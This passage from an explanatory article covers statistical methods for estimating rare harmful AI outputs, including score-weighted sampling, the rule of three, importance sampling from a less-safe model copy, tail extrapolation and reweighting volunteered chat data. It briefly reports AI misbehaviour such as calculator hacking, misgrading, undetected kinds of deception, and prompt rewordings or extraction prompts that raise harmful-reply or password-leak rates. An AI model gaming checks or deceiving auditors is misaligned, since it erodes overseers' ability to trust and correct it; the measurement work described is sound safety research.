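With Pinterest's settings, $C_i$ cancels against the views in $p_i$, and each sampled pin simply counts as $1/(s_i + \epsilon)$. This makes it easy to see why a wrong score does not bias the result. Suppose a violating pin should have had a score of 0.9 but the model gave it 0.1. The system is then about nine times less likely to draw it, and counts it about nine times as heavily when it does. The score affects only where the labels go. (Dividing one estimate by another does introduce a slight bias, but it shrinks as the sample grows.)

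The system stores how each sampled pin's views divide among countries, parts of the app and other segments, so one daily sample serves for many breakdowns. If $C_{ig}$ is the number of pin $i$'s views in segment $g$, and $D_g$ is the segment's total views from the logs, then

$$\hat{\theta}_g = \frac{1}{D_g} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \frac{C_{ig}\, Y_i}{p_i}$$

A pin with 7,000 views in the home feed and 3,000 in search contributes to both estimates. Estimating the rate for a segment that was not in the original plan doesn't require a new sample. A chatbot developer could break down one sample by language or subject in the same way, although the counts soon become very small. If a country has 1% of the invented week's traffic in every stratum, a Neyman sample of 3,000 would contain a harmful conversation from that country about once in eight weeks.

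### What the simulation found

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so Dobi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating. For each setting of $\gamma$, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items.

| Exponent on the score | Violating share of sample | Width of 95% interval, compared with $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 times |
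| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 2 | not given | about 0.85 times |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. Without the score, the same improvement would take about 3.4 times as many labels. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was wider than at $\gamma = 0$, which ignores the score. With an exponent of 4, an item that scores 0.1 is about 4,000 times less likely to be sampled than an equally viewed item that scores 0.8, so when one is sampled, its large weight dominates the estimate. The estimates averaged 7.5% above the truth over the 500 repetitions, which the researchers attributed to instability in small effective samples.

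Sampling in proportion to the score ($\gamma = 1$) did well in the simulation because the scores are not probabilities. If they were, the square-root rule implies that it would have gained nothing. Violating items had an average score of 0.8 and the others 0.2. An item with a score of 0.8 was four times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.2, but about 70,000 times as likely to be violating, so this sampling favored risky items far less than sampling in proportion to their actual risk would have. An exponent of one half is a better starting point for a developer whose classifier outputs well-calibrated probabilities.

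The researchers also simulated an outdated scoring model by making its scores worse at separating violating items from the rest, without changing the sampling rule. In the severe case, the interval became 63% wider but was still about 12% narrower than the interval from sampling by views alone. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. In production, Pinterest checks each new version of a scoring model by comparing estimates based on the old and new scores. It has so far seen modest changes in interval width but not in the level of prevalence.

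The effective sample size on Pinterest's dashboards works less well than the other diagnostics. It is the size of an equally weighted random sample that would give the same precision, and the dashboards calculate it from the weights alone. At $\gamma = 1$ it was only 43% of the number of labels. Under the planning formula that Dobi and colleagues suggest, that implies an interval about 50% wider than with views only, but the simulated interval was 46% narrower. The calculation treats all weights alike, although for a rare harm the weights of the harmful records matter far more than the others. The effective sample size also stayed roughly flat when outdated scores widened the interval. Dobi and colleagues recommend also watching the number of violating items, which did fall in that case.

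In production, using the score raised the violating share of the sample 6-fold, 10.8-fold and 11.4-fold in three policy areas. The samples therefore contained many more violations, but the result for $\gamma = 4$ shows that we cannot infer from these increases how much the intervals narrowed.

Pinterest can detect a 5% relative change in one policy area's weekly prevalence with 10,000 labels a day, or 70,000 a week. In the invented week, Neyman allocation would need about 6 million labels to detect the same change. Either violations in Pinterest's policy area are much more common than 38.8 per 100,000, or its score picks out violations much better than three crude strata do. A chatbot developer who uses the same system may therefore need many more labels than Pinterest does.

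A single heavily weighted pin can still distort a day's estimate. Pinterest resamples the day's draws many times to find the pins that affect the estimate most. When prevalence appears to jump, it sends those pins to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

### Skewed samples in AI research

OpenAI makes forecasts using deployment simulations, in which a new model writes the next reply in real past conversations. Williams and colleagues chose those conversations uniformly at random, but they suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling, "skewing the sample to make misalignment more likely", and then correct for the bias. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

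Skewing the sample is harder in a simulation than on Pinterest, because the reply does not exist yet when the developer selects the conversation. A classifier can detect that a user is talking about suicide, but it cannot detect an invented search result that the new model has yet to write. The developer could have the model write many more replies than it can afford to grade, score them with a cheap classifier, and sample from those. This moves some of the cost from grading replies to generating them.

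OpenAI also has a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier is a simple model that turns that list into a probability. According to the one-sentence description on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, LASER combines these classifiers with reasoning models "to identify high-value data for evaluation". The name suggests a loop in which the reasoning model's labels train the classifier, which then picks the next batch. The description does not mention weighting the results back to all traffic, which OpenAI would need to do to estimate a harm rate, though not to find valuable data. It could calculate that rate from LASER's selections only if it gave every conversation some chance of selection and recorded that chance.

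Many datasets fail that condition by design. *AICompanionBench* (2026) started with 43,851 conversations between people and AI companions and used language models to screen them for unsafe ones. Only the 8,666 that at least two models flagged went on to a further round, and a person reviewed 2,295 of those, all flagged by four or more of the six models. The other 35,185 conversations had no chance of review after the first round. If 1% of them were unsafe, no weighting could recover those roughly 350 cases. The benchmark is meant to test how well models judge unsafe conversations, which doesn't require a known rate. But dividing the number of confirmed cases by 43,851 gives a figure that depends on which conversations the screening models flagged.

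A dataset can serve both purposes if part of it is a plain random sample. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something said earlier, outside the current thread. This is not a harm, but it is uncommon enough to raise the same problem. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40 (3.4%) did, so the researchers added a second group of messages rich in such cases and kept the two groups separate. Across both groups, 404 of 1,533 messages (26%) depend on something outside the current thread, nearly eight times the rate in the random sample. The researchers use only the random sample to estimate how often messages depend on earlier threads.

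Setting aside a random part is simple and avoids weighting errors. But the enriched messages then don't make the rate more precise, and it is based on 40 cases. Those cases come from only ten people, two of whom wrote or received 73% of all the messages, so the rate describes these relationships much better than it describes companion users in general.

Enriching a sample and then reweighting it is more efficient, but only if the weights account for everything that influenced selection. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend AI agents. An automated scan of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. The rate was 38.7% in a sample of 1,218 skills, because the researchers had enriched that sample to get enough cases of each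 kind.

They then weighted the sample to match the population. Skills with executable scripts made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the population, so each got a weight of $0.115/0.40 = 0.29$, and skills without scripts got 1.48. The larger marketplace supplied half of the sample but 64.4% of the population, so its skills got a weight of 1.29, and those from the smaller one got 0.71. These weights average about one, whereas a design weight is the number of population records that each sampled record represents, but both serve the same purpose. Each skill's final weight is its script weight multiplied by its marketplace weight, for example 0.37 for a skill with scripts from the larger marketplace. The multiplication is exact only if scripts are equally common in both marketplaces, or if the sample reproduces the difference between them.

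The weighted rate was 27.3%, close to the 26.1% from the full scan. The 1.2-percentage-point difference is smaller than the standard error, about 1.5 points for a sample of this size with these weights.

The agreement is encouraging but partly lucky, because the sample also deliberately included more skills with rare types of vulnerability, and no weight accounts for that. This may have raised the rate substantially. The study reports that the odds of a vulnerability are 2.12 times as high in skills with scripts. If that holds across the population, oversampling skills with scripts would raise the rate from 26.1% to about 31%, well short of 38.7%. The mix of marketplaces could explain the rest only if their vulnerability rates differed by more than 50 percentage points. Selecting skills partly for being vulnerable raises the rate even among skills with the same marketplace and the same use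 of scripts, so weighting by marketplace and script use cannot reliably remove the excess. To correct for it, the researchers would have had to record how much more likely each vulnerable skill was to enter the sample.

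## Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Sampling risky conversations more heavily reduces the work needed to estimate how often a harm occurs, but the sample may still contain no cases of it. The estimate and its reported standard error are then both zero, although the true rate may not be.

### What zero cases show

If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen conversations include no harmful one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

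$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With any higher rate, more than 95% of samples would contain at least one case.

In the invented week, most samples of 1,000 ordinary conversations contain no harm. The rule then gives an upper bound of 300 per 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate in that stratum. A sample of a million randomly chosen messages with no harmful cases would lower the bound to 3 per million. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that bound would still be consistent with up to 7,800 harmful replies a day.

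Developers often publish zeros without such a bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) states that "Zero is not a rate" and mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If those runs were independent, the true misgrading rate could be as high as 0.11%, or about one in 930.

The required sample size grows quickly as the reliability standard rises. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that telling 99.9% reliability from 99.999% takes a prohibitive number of model runs. By the rule of three, a developer needs 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% and 300,000 to support a claim of 99.999%. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million runs.

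### OpenAI's threshold for unforeseen failures

The rule of three assumes that someone would recognise a case when they saw it. That is doubtful for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of, because no grader has instructions to look for it. Williams and colleagues therefore asked how common a new kind would have to be before their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic would reliably find it. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They limited the total risk of missing any of them to 5%, which allows 0.5% for each kind.

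The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ at which a kind would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of at most 0.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\, \theta^k (1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

For a sample of about 700,000 conversations, the answer is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. A kind that common would appear 20 times on average. The average has to be above ten because counts vary by chance, and a kind expected exactly ten times would fall short in 46% of samples.

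The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If its assumptions hold, any kind it missed made up less than 0.00286% of the traffic that OpenAI sampled. At the same volume, a kind just below that threshold would still occur about 74,000 times a day.

Increasing the limit of ten new kinds to 100 would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%. The result depends much more on the assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears ten times. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences, at random, and needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double. If it could not recognise some kind of deception at all, no sample would be large enough to reveal it.

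The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking. The audit would have found it in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking is relatively common. Its rate in GPT-5.4's traffic was about 12 times the threshold.

### Rare requests and rare replies

A harm can be rare because few users send the messages that lead to it. It can also be rare because the model answers a given message badly only once in many tries, since language models choose their words partly by chance. Let $D(x)$ be the share of real use that consists of prompt $x$, meaning everything in the conversation up to the reply. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's reply to it is harmful. The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, weighted by how often each occurs:

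$$R = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x)$$

A random sample of prompts with one reply to each gives an unbiased estimate of $R$. If replies are the main cost, it is also the best design, because a reply to a new prompt adds at least as much information about $R$ as a second reply to an old one. But it gives almost no information about how $p(x)$ varies across prompts.

Suppose two chatbots both have a harm rate of one in 10,000. The first always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others, while the second has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to each prompt. Sampling one reply per prompt gives the same harm rate for both, on average. But someone who sends the second chatbot the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, whatever the request. Repeating a request to the first chatbot doesn't change the chance of harm.

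In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden failures in five open models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request, they first took one reply in which the model always chose its most likely next word, then took 10,000 random replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
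|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request that draws one harmful reply in 10,000 the same as a request that always draws one, so it is not a harm rate, even for these requests. False alarms also add up, as they do in long conversations. If one in 10,000 harmless replies were wrongly flagged as harmful, a perfectly safe model would score 63%.

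### Weighting replies from a less safe copy

If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 tries, 500 replies to that prompt will contain only 0.05 failures on average. To estimate such low rates, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the logic of design weights to replies. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, and draw replies from the copy. They then weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

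Let $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ be those two probabilities for reply $y$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. With $k$ replies from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

It is unbiased because the copy's probabilities cancel when we average over everything the copy might write:

$$\sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\, h(y) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, h(y) = p(x)$$

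The copy must have some chance of writing every harmful reply that the original could write, just as every conversation in a probability sample needs some chance of selection.

Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 100,000 tries and the copy writes it once in ten. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/10,000. A batch of 1,000 replies from the copy contains about 100 such replies, and their weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000, the original model's rate. The original model would need 100,000 tries on average to produce one case.

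Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies, and they judged the weighted method 10 to 20 times more efficient overall. However, they left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so the comparison barely tests the smallest estimates. One of these is 5 in a trillion, and checking it directly would take about 200 billion ordinary replies for each expected harmful one.

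The same study shows that the chance of a harmful reply can depend heavily on a prompt's exact wording. The researchers had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users sent all 26 versions equally often, that rewording alone would raise the average to at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original estimate.

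### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Even a developer that knows the exact failure probability of every test prompt can test only a small fraction of the prompts users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest failure probabilities among tested prompts to predict the highest among untested ones. Let $Q(n)$ now be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest observed probability is a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$. The aim is to predict $Q(n)$ for much larger $n$.

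The researchers take the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities and convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. The line implies that

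$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\, n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are constants that come from the fit. Here is an example with made-up numbers in which $c$ is 0.176, so that each tenfold increase in $n$ reduces $-\ln Q(n)$ by a third:

| One prompt in | Reaches a failure probability of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test of 1,000 prompts |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test of 1,000 prompts |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Extrapolation |
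| 100,000 | 1.7% | Extrapolation |

Each prompt in such a test would be unlikely to produce a harmful reply on a single try, but the line predicts that a service receiving 100,000 prompts will get one that produces a harmful reply about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

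These are predictions about the worst prompt, which is a different quantity from the harm rate. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure in $n$ prompts, which is closer to it:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p(x_i)\big) \approx 1 - e^{-nR}$$

With 1,000 test prompts, the average error for this quantity was a factor of about 20. A developer can still use a forecast that far off to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or the first decade, but not to show that a new model has halved the rate. In most of the tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text for each substance, because a computer can calculate that without generating any replies. A model can give the same information worded in many other ways, so those probabilities understate the chance of a harmful reply.

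### Estimating without finding a bad prompt

When a harm comes from a few unusual inputs, another option is to extrapolate from what happens inside the model. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that do not require finding an input that makes the model fail, because there are too many inputs to search.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes one such method. It records a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer, for a sample of inputs. It then fits a probability distribution to these activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the unwanted output. The estimate can be above zero even when no sampled input causes that output.

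The result depends heavily on the fitted distribution, and the method treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and that the resulting error mostly makes rare events look too common. Because overestimates can waste an auditor's time on false alarms and underestimates can hide real failures, the paper proposes scoring rules for comparing such estimates.

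### Later ways to estimate rare replies

Logit-path extrapolation, from May 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't weight its replies. It blends the two versions' probabilities for each next word in different proportions. The developer measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, draws a straight line through the logarithms of those rates, and extends the line to estimate the original model's rate.

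Reichherzer and colleagues reduce this to a single blend. Let $\alpha$ be the setting that controls the blend, $P(\alpha)$ the failure rate at that setting and $s$ the slope of its logarithm. The forecast for another setting $\beta$ is

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(\alpha)\, e^{(\beta - \alpha)s}$$

Estimating a slope normally requires at least two points, but $s$ can be estimated from one by computing how fast the probability of each sampled failure changes with $\alpha$ and averaging those rates over the failures.

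Long extrapolations magnify errors in the slope. In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at $\alpha = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 2, the rate at $\alpha = 0$ would be about 1.5 in 100,000. A slope 10% higher would reduce that rate by a factor of about 2.5.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers counted directly. The method needed about 1,000 graded replies to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short programming tasks in which insecure code counted as a failure.

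The tests also show when importance sampling breaks down. The table gives each method's estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect result. Both methods used the same replies. The second column is the share of the target model's failures that also turned up among the blended model's replies:

| Counted failure rate | Failures also found in the blend | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
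|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the blended model failed in different ways from the target model, and importance sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a rare batch would include one of the target model's failures that most batches miss, with a very large weight. A developer who sees only one batch gets no warning, because nothing in it shows that those failures exist.

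Weighted ensemble sampling does not use the less safe copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies at once from the original model, give each an equal weight, and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They copy replies in the small groups that seem more likely to turn harmful, drop some from the crowded groups, and divide each group's total weight equally among its remaining replies. The final weights of the harmful replies add up to an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, even if the grouping is poor.

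Good grouping makes the estimate more precise, but the gains so far are modest. In a test on one prompt, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished text was less than half as efficient. With 14,336 replies per run, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate being estimated. The standard deviation was about 2.9 for ordinary sampling and 3.7 for the method of Angell and colleagues, which was therefore less precise than ordinary sampling.

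The clearest advantage of weighted ensembles is that the developer can reuse the replies after changing the definition of harm. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because the altered model rarely wrote the milder replies that were toxic only under the new definition.

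### Real use and new kinds of failure

All the methods for rare replies estimate $p(x)$ for prompts that somebody supplies, such as benchmark requests or programming tasks. A harm rate also depends on $D(x)$, the mix of prompts in actual use, so even an exact result for the supplied prompts is not a harm rate, just as a benchmark score is not.

A developer could combine the two by drawing prompts at random from its logs and estimating $p(x)$ for each. With $n$ prompts and $k$ ordinary replies to each, the variance of the estimated harm rate has two parts:

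$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p(x))}{n} + \frac{E[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}{nk}$$

Importance sampling and related methods can shrink only the second part of the variance. For the chatbot that fails on every prompt once in 10,000 tries, the second part is the whole variance, and one well-measured prompt would be enough. For the chatbot that always fails on one prompt in 10,000, the second part is already zero, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has a standard error as large as the harm rate even if every $p(x)$ is exact. The huge differences between rewordings suggest that real models are a good deal like the second chatbot. To estimate their harm rates precisely, a developer also needs more prompts or a better way of choosing them, such as stratified sampling.

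Extrapolating across prompts also assumes that untested prompts resemble tested ones. Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to accurately predict the risk of "unseen" requests, but they had split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so almost every unseen request was a rewording of one they had already tested. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test prompts and their simulated deployment from the same source, and say they did not study changes in what users ask.

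*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies when the method of Jones and colleagues goes wrong. The method normally predicts too much risk, which is the safer error. It can predict too little when a rare kind of prompt makes the model fail in a different way and the test set happens to contain no prompts of that kind. In one illustration, a language model was told to keep a password secret, and a few prompts were unusually good at extracting it. The fitted line put the highest chance of a leak at 35%, when it was 93%. The researchers propose training the model until its failures follow the line more closely, but their training prompts already included the rare kind. It is unclear how a developer could do the same for a failure that nobody has found yet.

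They also found that, in real conversations from WildChat, the shape of the tail differed greatly between measures, such as toxicity and reply length, and between sample sizes. So if a line fits one harm well, that is weak evidence that it will fit another.

New products can also create failures that even a better sample of old conversations could not contain. Williams and colleagues warn that if a model gains a new ability, such as control of a user's email, past prompts may not trigger the risks that come with it.

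If the test prompts are a random sample of real use, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common an unseen kind of prompt is likely to be. A kind absent from 1,000 such prompts probably makes up no more than 0.3% of use. But if the model always fails on it, a kind at that limit would still add 300 harmful replies per 100,000, whatever the fitted line predicts.

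## Reweighting volunteered conversations to match known totals

Researchers outside an AI company can rarely draw a random sample of its traffic, so they mostly work with conversations that people volunteered, such as those in WildChat. Nobody knows how likely any conversation was to end up in such a set (its inclusion probability), so researchers can't calculate design weights. But they may know some totals for the target population, such as the share of conversations in English, and can choose weights that make the volunteered set match those totals.

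### Weighting by cell

The simplest method is post-stratification. The researcher sorts the conversations into cells after collecting them, for example by subject. If the set has $n$ conversations, $n_k$ of them in cell $k$, and that cell makes up a share $W_k$ of the target population, each conversation in the cell gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{n\,W_k}{n_k}$$

These weights average one, so a conversation with a weight of 2 counts double. The estimated harm rate is $\sum_k W_k \hat{r}_k$, the same sum as for a stratified random sample.

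In a stratified random sample, chance decides which conversations from each stratum get in. In a volunteered set the users decided, so the estimate depends on an assumption: within each cell, the included and the missing conversations fail at the same rate. If $v_k$ is the failure rate among the kind of conversations that people volunteer and $r_k$ the rate among all conversations in the cell, the bias is

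$$\text{Bias} = \sum_k W_k\,(v_k - r_k)$$

Knowing every $W_k$ exactly does not reduce it. Raking and calibration weighting, which need less information about the population, depend on the same assumption.

Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which deals with predicting a model's performance after deployment, pairs it with a second condition, overlap, which requires that every kind of case in the target population have some chance of appearing in the sample. Selection on observables fails in medicine when doctors decide whom to test partly by signs of severity that nobody records, and it fails for chatbots when a user keeps a conversation private because of its content.

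### Raking a table by hand

Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell, but often only the separate totals are available. A researcher may know how much of the traffic is in English and how much comes through the website, but not how much is both. Raking, which W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan introduced in 1940, needs only the separate totals. It adjusts the weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats until the weights match all the totals at once.

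Suppose a volunteered set of 1,000 conversations is 60% English and 70% web, while the real traffic is 50% English and 40% web. The first step multiplies the 600 English conversations by 500/600 and the 400 others by 500/400. The second step multiplies the web conversations, which now count as 708.3, by 400/708.3, and the mobile ones by 600/291.7. That upsets the language totals, so the researcher adjusts them again:

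| Step | English, web | English, mobile | Other, web | Other, mobile | English share | Web share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered set | 400 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| Match language | 333.3 | 166.7 | 375.0 | 125.0 | 50% | 70.8% |
| Match platform | 188.2 | 342.9 | 211.8 | 257.1 | 53.1% | 40% |
| Match language | 177.2 | 322.8 | 225.8 | 274.2 | 50% | 40.3% |
| Match platform | 175.9 | 324.4 | 224.1 | 275.6 | 50.03% | 40% |
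| Final result | 175.8 | 324.2 | 224.2 | 275.8 | 50% | 40% |

Dividing the last row by the first gives weights of 0.44 for English web conversations, 1.62 for English mobile, 0.75 for other web and 2.76 for other mobile.

Suppose graders find 4, 4, 6 and 5 harmful conversations in the four cells, which are failure rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5%. The unweighted harm rate is 1.9%. The raked rate is 2.65%, because the volunteers used the mobile app less than real users do and the model fails more often in the app.

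The two totals don't determine the whole table. English web conversations could make up anything from 0% to 40% of the traffic without changing either total, and the harm rate would then range from 2.3% to 3.1%. Raking picks 17.6% because it preserves the association between language and platform in the volunteered set. The odds ratio, which measures that association, is the same before and after:

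$$\frac{400 \times 100}{200 \times 300} = \frac{175.8 \times 275.8}{324.2 \times 224.2} = 0.67$$

If real users combine language and platform differently from the raked sample, the raked estimate can be wrong even when each cell's failure rate is right. The estimate would still be correct if switching from web to mobile added the same number of percentage points to the failure rate in both language groups, but here it adds one point in English and three in other languages.

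*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports the same limit with panels of simulated survey respondents. The panels' shares for single characteristics, such as age, were off by up to 5.4 percentage points. Raking the panels changed one summary score from 17.56 to 17.71 and another from 10.64 to 10.60. The paper notes that raking can't make up for missing evidence about how the characteristics combine.

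### Calibration weighting

In 1992 Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal showed that post-stratification and raking are both cases of a more general method, calibration weighting. The researcher looks for the weights that differ least from the starting weights while matching every known total. If all starting weights are 1, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i G(w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\, x_i = X$$

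where $x_i$ lists the known characteristics of conversation $i$, $X$ lists their totals scaled to the size of the set, and $G$ measures how far a weight is from 1. Choosing $G(w) = w \ln w - w + 1$ gives raking. The totals can also be amounts, such as the average number of messages per conversation.

Another common choice, $G(w) = (w-1)^2/2$, needs no repeated steps because the weights solve a set of linear equations. For the same 1,000 conversations, it gives weights of 0.34, 1.82, 0.88 and 2.36, and a harm rate of 2.57%. Both sets of weights match the totals exactly, and the data don't show which harm rate is closer to the truth. The linear version can also produce negative weights, which raking never does. If only 15% of traffic came through the website, each English web conversation would get a weight of −0.06.

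Published totals often come from samples, so they have errors of their own. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops a related method for researchers who have only summary statistics for the target population. It accounts for the uncertainty in those statistics and includes a test of whether the assumed form of the weights is right.

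### What uneven weights cost

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted conversations end up carrying much of it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed calculating as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the raked example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 1,531, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/1{,}531$, or about 653. A confidence interval would be about 24% wider than one from 1,000 equally weighted conversations.

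Far smaller adjustments barely reduce the effective sample size. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raked a set of invented people to one set of reference figures, and the weights ranged only from 0.913 to 1.093. By Kish's formula, the loss would be less than 0.2% of the sample.

The formula is misleading when the weights are related to the harm, as on Pinterest's dashboards. It made the effective sample size look too small there, but makes it look too large in the raked example. The heaviest weights fall on mobile conversations in other languages, which also fail most often. If the cell totals are right, the standard error is about 0.71 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of about 511 conversations.

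Researchers often trim extreme weights by capping them and spreading the excess over the other records. Capping the weights in the example at 2 raises Kish's effective sample size from 653 to 746 and lowers the standard error to about 0.60 points. But the weighted set is then 55% English and 44% web, so it no longer matches the known totals. The estimated harm rate also falls from 2.65% to 2.41%.

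Whether trimming reduces the total error depends on the size of the set. If the raked estimate is unbiased, trimming adds a bias of about a quarter of a percentage point. With 1,000 conversations, trimming lowers the typical total error from 0.71 to 0.65 points. With 10,000 conversations in the same proportions, it would raise the error from 0.22 to 0.31 points, because the larger set reduces the standard error but not the bias. At about 2,300 conversations, the error is the same with or without trimming. A researcher should therefore publish both estimates, especially when a single cell accounts for most of the difference between them.

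Small weights also help with privacy. For its published usage statistics, OpenAI weights each message so that every day counts for its true share of the month's messages, and no weight exceeds 1.5. OpenAI then adds differential-privacy noise to the counts, and the noise must be large enough to hide the most heavily weighted message. If a message could have a weight of 15, the same privacy guarantee would require about ten times as much noise.

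### WildChat and real traffic

WildChat is the volunteered set that researchers know most about. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected it by hosting two free public chatbots on the website Hugging Face. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) explains that users had no accounts and had to agree to share their transcripts, IP addresses and request headers to get access. The version most studies use has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 of them in English.

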